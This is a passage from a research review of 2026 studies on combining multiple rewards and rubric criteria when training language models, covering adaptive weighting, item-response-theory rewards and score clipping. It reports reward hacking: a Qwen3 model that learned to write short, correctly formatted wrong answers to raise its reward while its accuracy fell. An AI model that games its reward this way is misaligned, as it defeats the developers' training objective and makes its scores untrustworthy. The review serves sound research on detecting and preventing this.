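An additive reward can fail in training even when it gives the best answers the highest score. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, giving one point each for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. The model had learned to write short, correctly formatted wrong answers, which score 2 out of 3.

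Yuan and colleagues found that training on an equally weighted sum of rewards lowered average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 55.9% to 37.5%. They attribute the drop to the fact that format and length are easier to learn than mathematics, and that once nearly all the answers are wrong, GRPO has few correct ones to reinforce. They then kept the sum but adjusted its weights during training, giving more weight to any reward that was low, unstable or no longer improving. Training with these adaptive weights raised accuracy from 55.9% to 60.7%.

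The reward had no interactions at any step, so fixing this failure did not require them. Fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the others gave only 45.9%, but under those weights a wrong answer that meets both other requirements ties with a correct answer that meets neither. The researchers did not try a larger fixed weight for accuracy or an accuracy gate, either of which would have broken the tie.

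Item response theory, the statistics behind many school tests, gives another way to allow for the difficulty of criteria. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) assume that each answer has a single hidden quality z and meets criterion j with probability Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ)). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the criterion separates good answers from bad. The reward is the most probable z given all the verdicts.

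Answers with equal totals can then get different rewards. Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, with a = 1 for each and a standard normal prior on quality. An answer that misses only the hardest criterion gets 0.34, and one that misses only the easiest gets 0.25. The effect of one verdict depends on the others, but this interaction comes from statistical inference, not from anyone's preferences. With a logistic curve in place of Φ, the rewards would rank answers the same way as a weighted sum.

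Across four data sets, with one training run for each, the method met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than the weighted sum did. Yazdani and colleagues measured success on rubric criteria, so the result doesn't show whether the method would prevent a fall in appropriateness like the one in the medical experiment. The model also treats meeting any criterion as a sign of quality, but meeting a criterion for detail isn't a sign of quality when the answer is wrong.

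A third problem arises when the judge gives graded scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the difference between its average score when answers meet it and when they don't. A criterion with a larger gain has more influence on the sum, even if the weights are equal. Yet using the true labels to equalise the gains reduced the share of answer sets that a Mistral 7B judge ranked perfectly from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling a criterion with a small gain also magnifies its noise.

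Fan and colleagues instead clip extreme scores before summing them. Suppose answer A meets two of three criteria and scores 3, 3 and −4, while answer B meets one and scores −2, −2 and 12. Without clipping, B wins by 8 to 2. The method splits the six scores into a low and a high cluster and clips them all to the range between the cluster medians, −2 and 3. A then wins by 4 to −1. Clipping raised the share of perfect rankings to 77.2%. A model trained on the clipped rewards scored 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 for one trained on the unclipped sum.

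These rankings can't reveal missing interactions, because Fan and colleagues define the true order by the number of criteria an answer meets. This definition also makes their comparison of weights hard to interpret. Using the benchmark's official importance weights lowered the share of perfect rankings in four of ten settings, but the measure counts all criteria equally, so a ranking doesn't score higher for reflecting their importance.

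### Telling the explanations apart

Extreme scores cannot explain the fall in medical appropriateness, because the training judge in that experiment gave yes-or-no verdicts, which clipping would not change. Unequal difficulty could still explain it. A direct test would be to train on the same medical rubrics twice, once with Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights and once with fixed weights that make the critical criteria outweigh all the others. If either weighted sum restored appropriateness as well as grouping did, the missing interactions would not be needed to explain the fall.

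The rubrics may also lack important criteria. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar reversal earlier in 2026 and attributed it to rubrics that leave important failures unspecified. The newer experiment includes a partial test. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, asking the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness changed as follows:

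| Reward | Original criteria | One criterion added |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

The added criterion helped by 8.2 points under the sum and 6.3 under ProRubric, so the two remedies seem to fix largely separate problems. Even with both, appropriateness remained 11 points below the untrained model. The researchers acknowledge that the new criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so some of its benefit was to be expected. It also had a large weight, at least a fifth of the original total.

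None of these experiments measures the interaction in people's preferences. To measure it, physicians could compare four versions of the same answer, with and without the urgent referral and with and without extra tips. If the log-odds in favour of the tips were the same with and without the referral, a sum would have the right form, and the problem would be its weights, its missing criteria or the training. A gate gives the tips more credit when the referral is present. The physicians' objection to buried referrals suggests that enough tips could instead make an answer with a referral worse, and a gate would still reward them.
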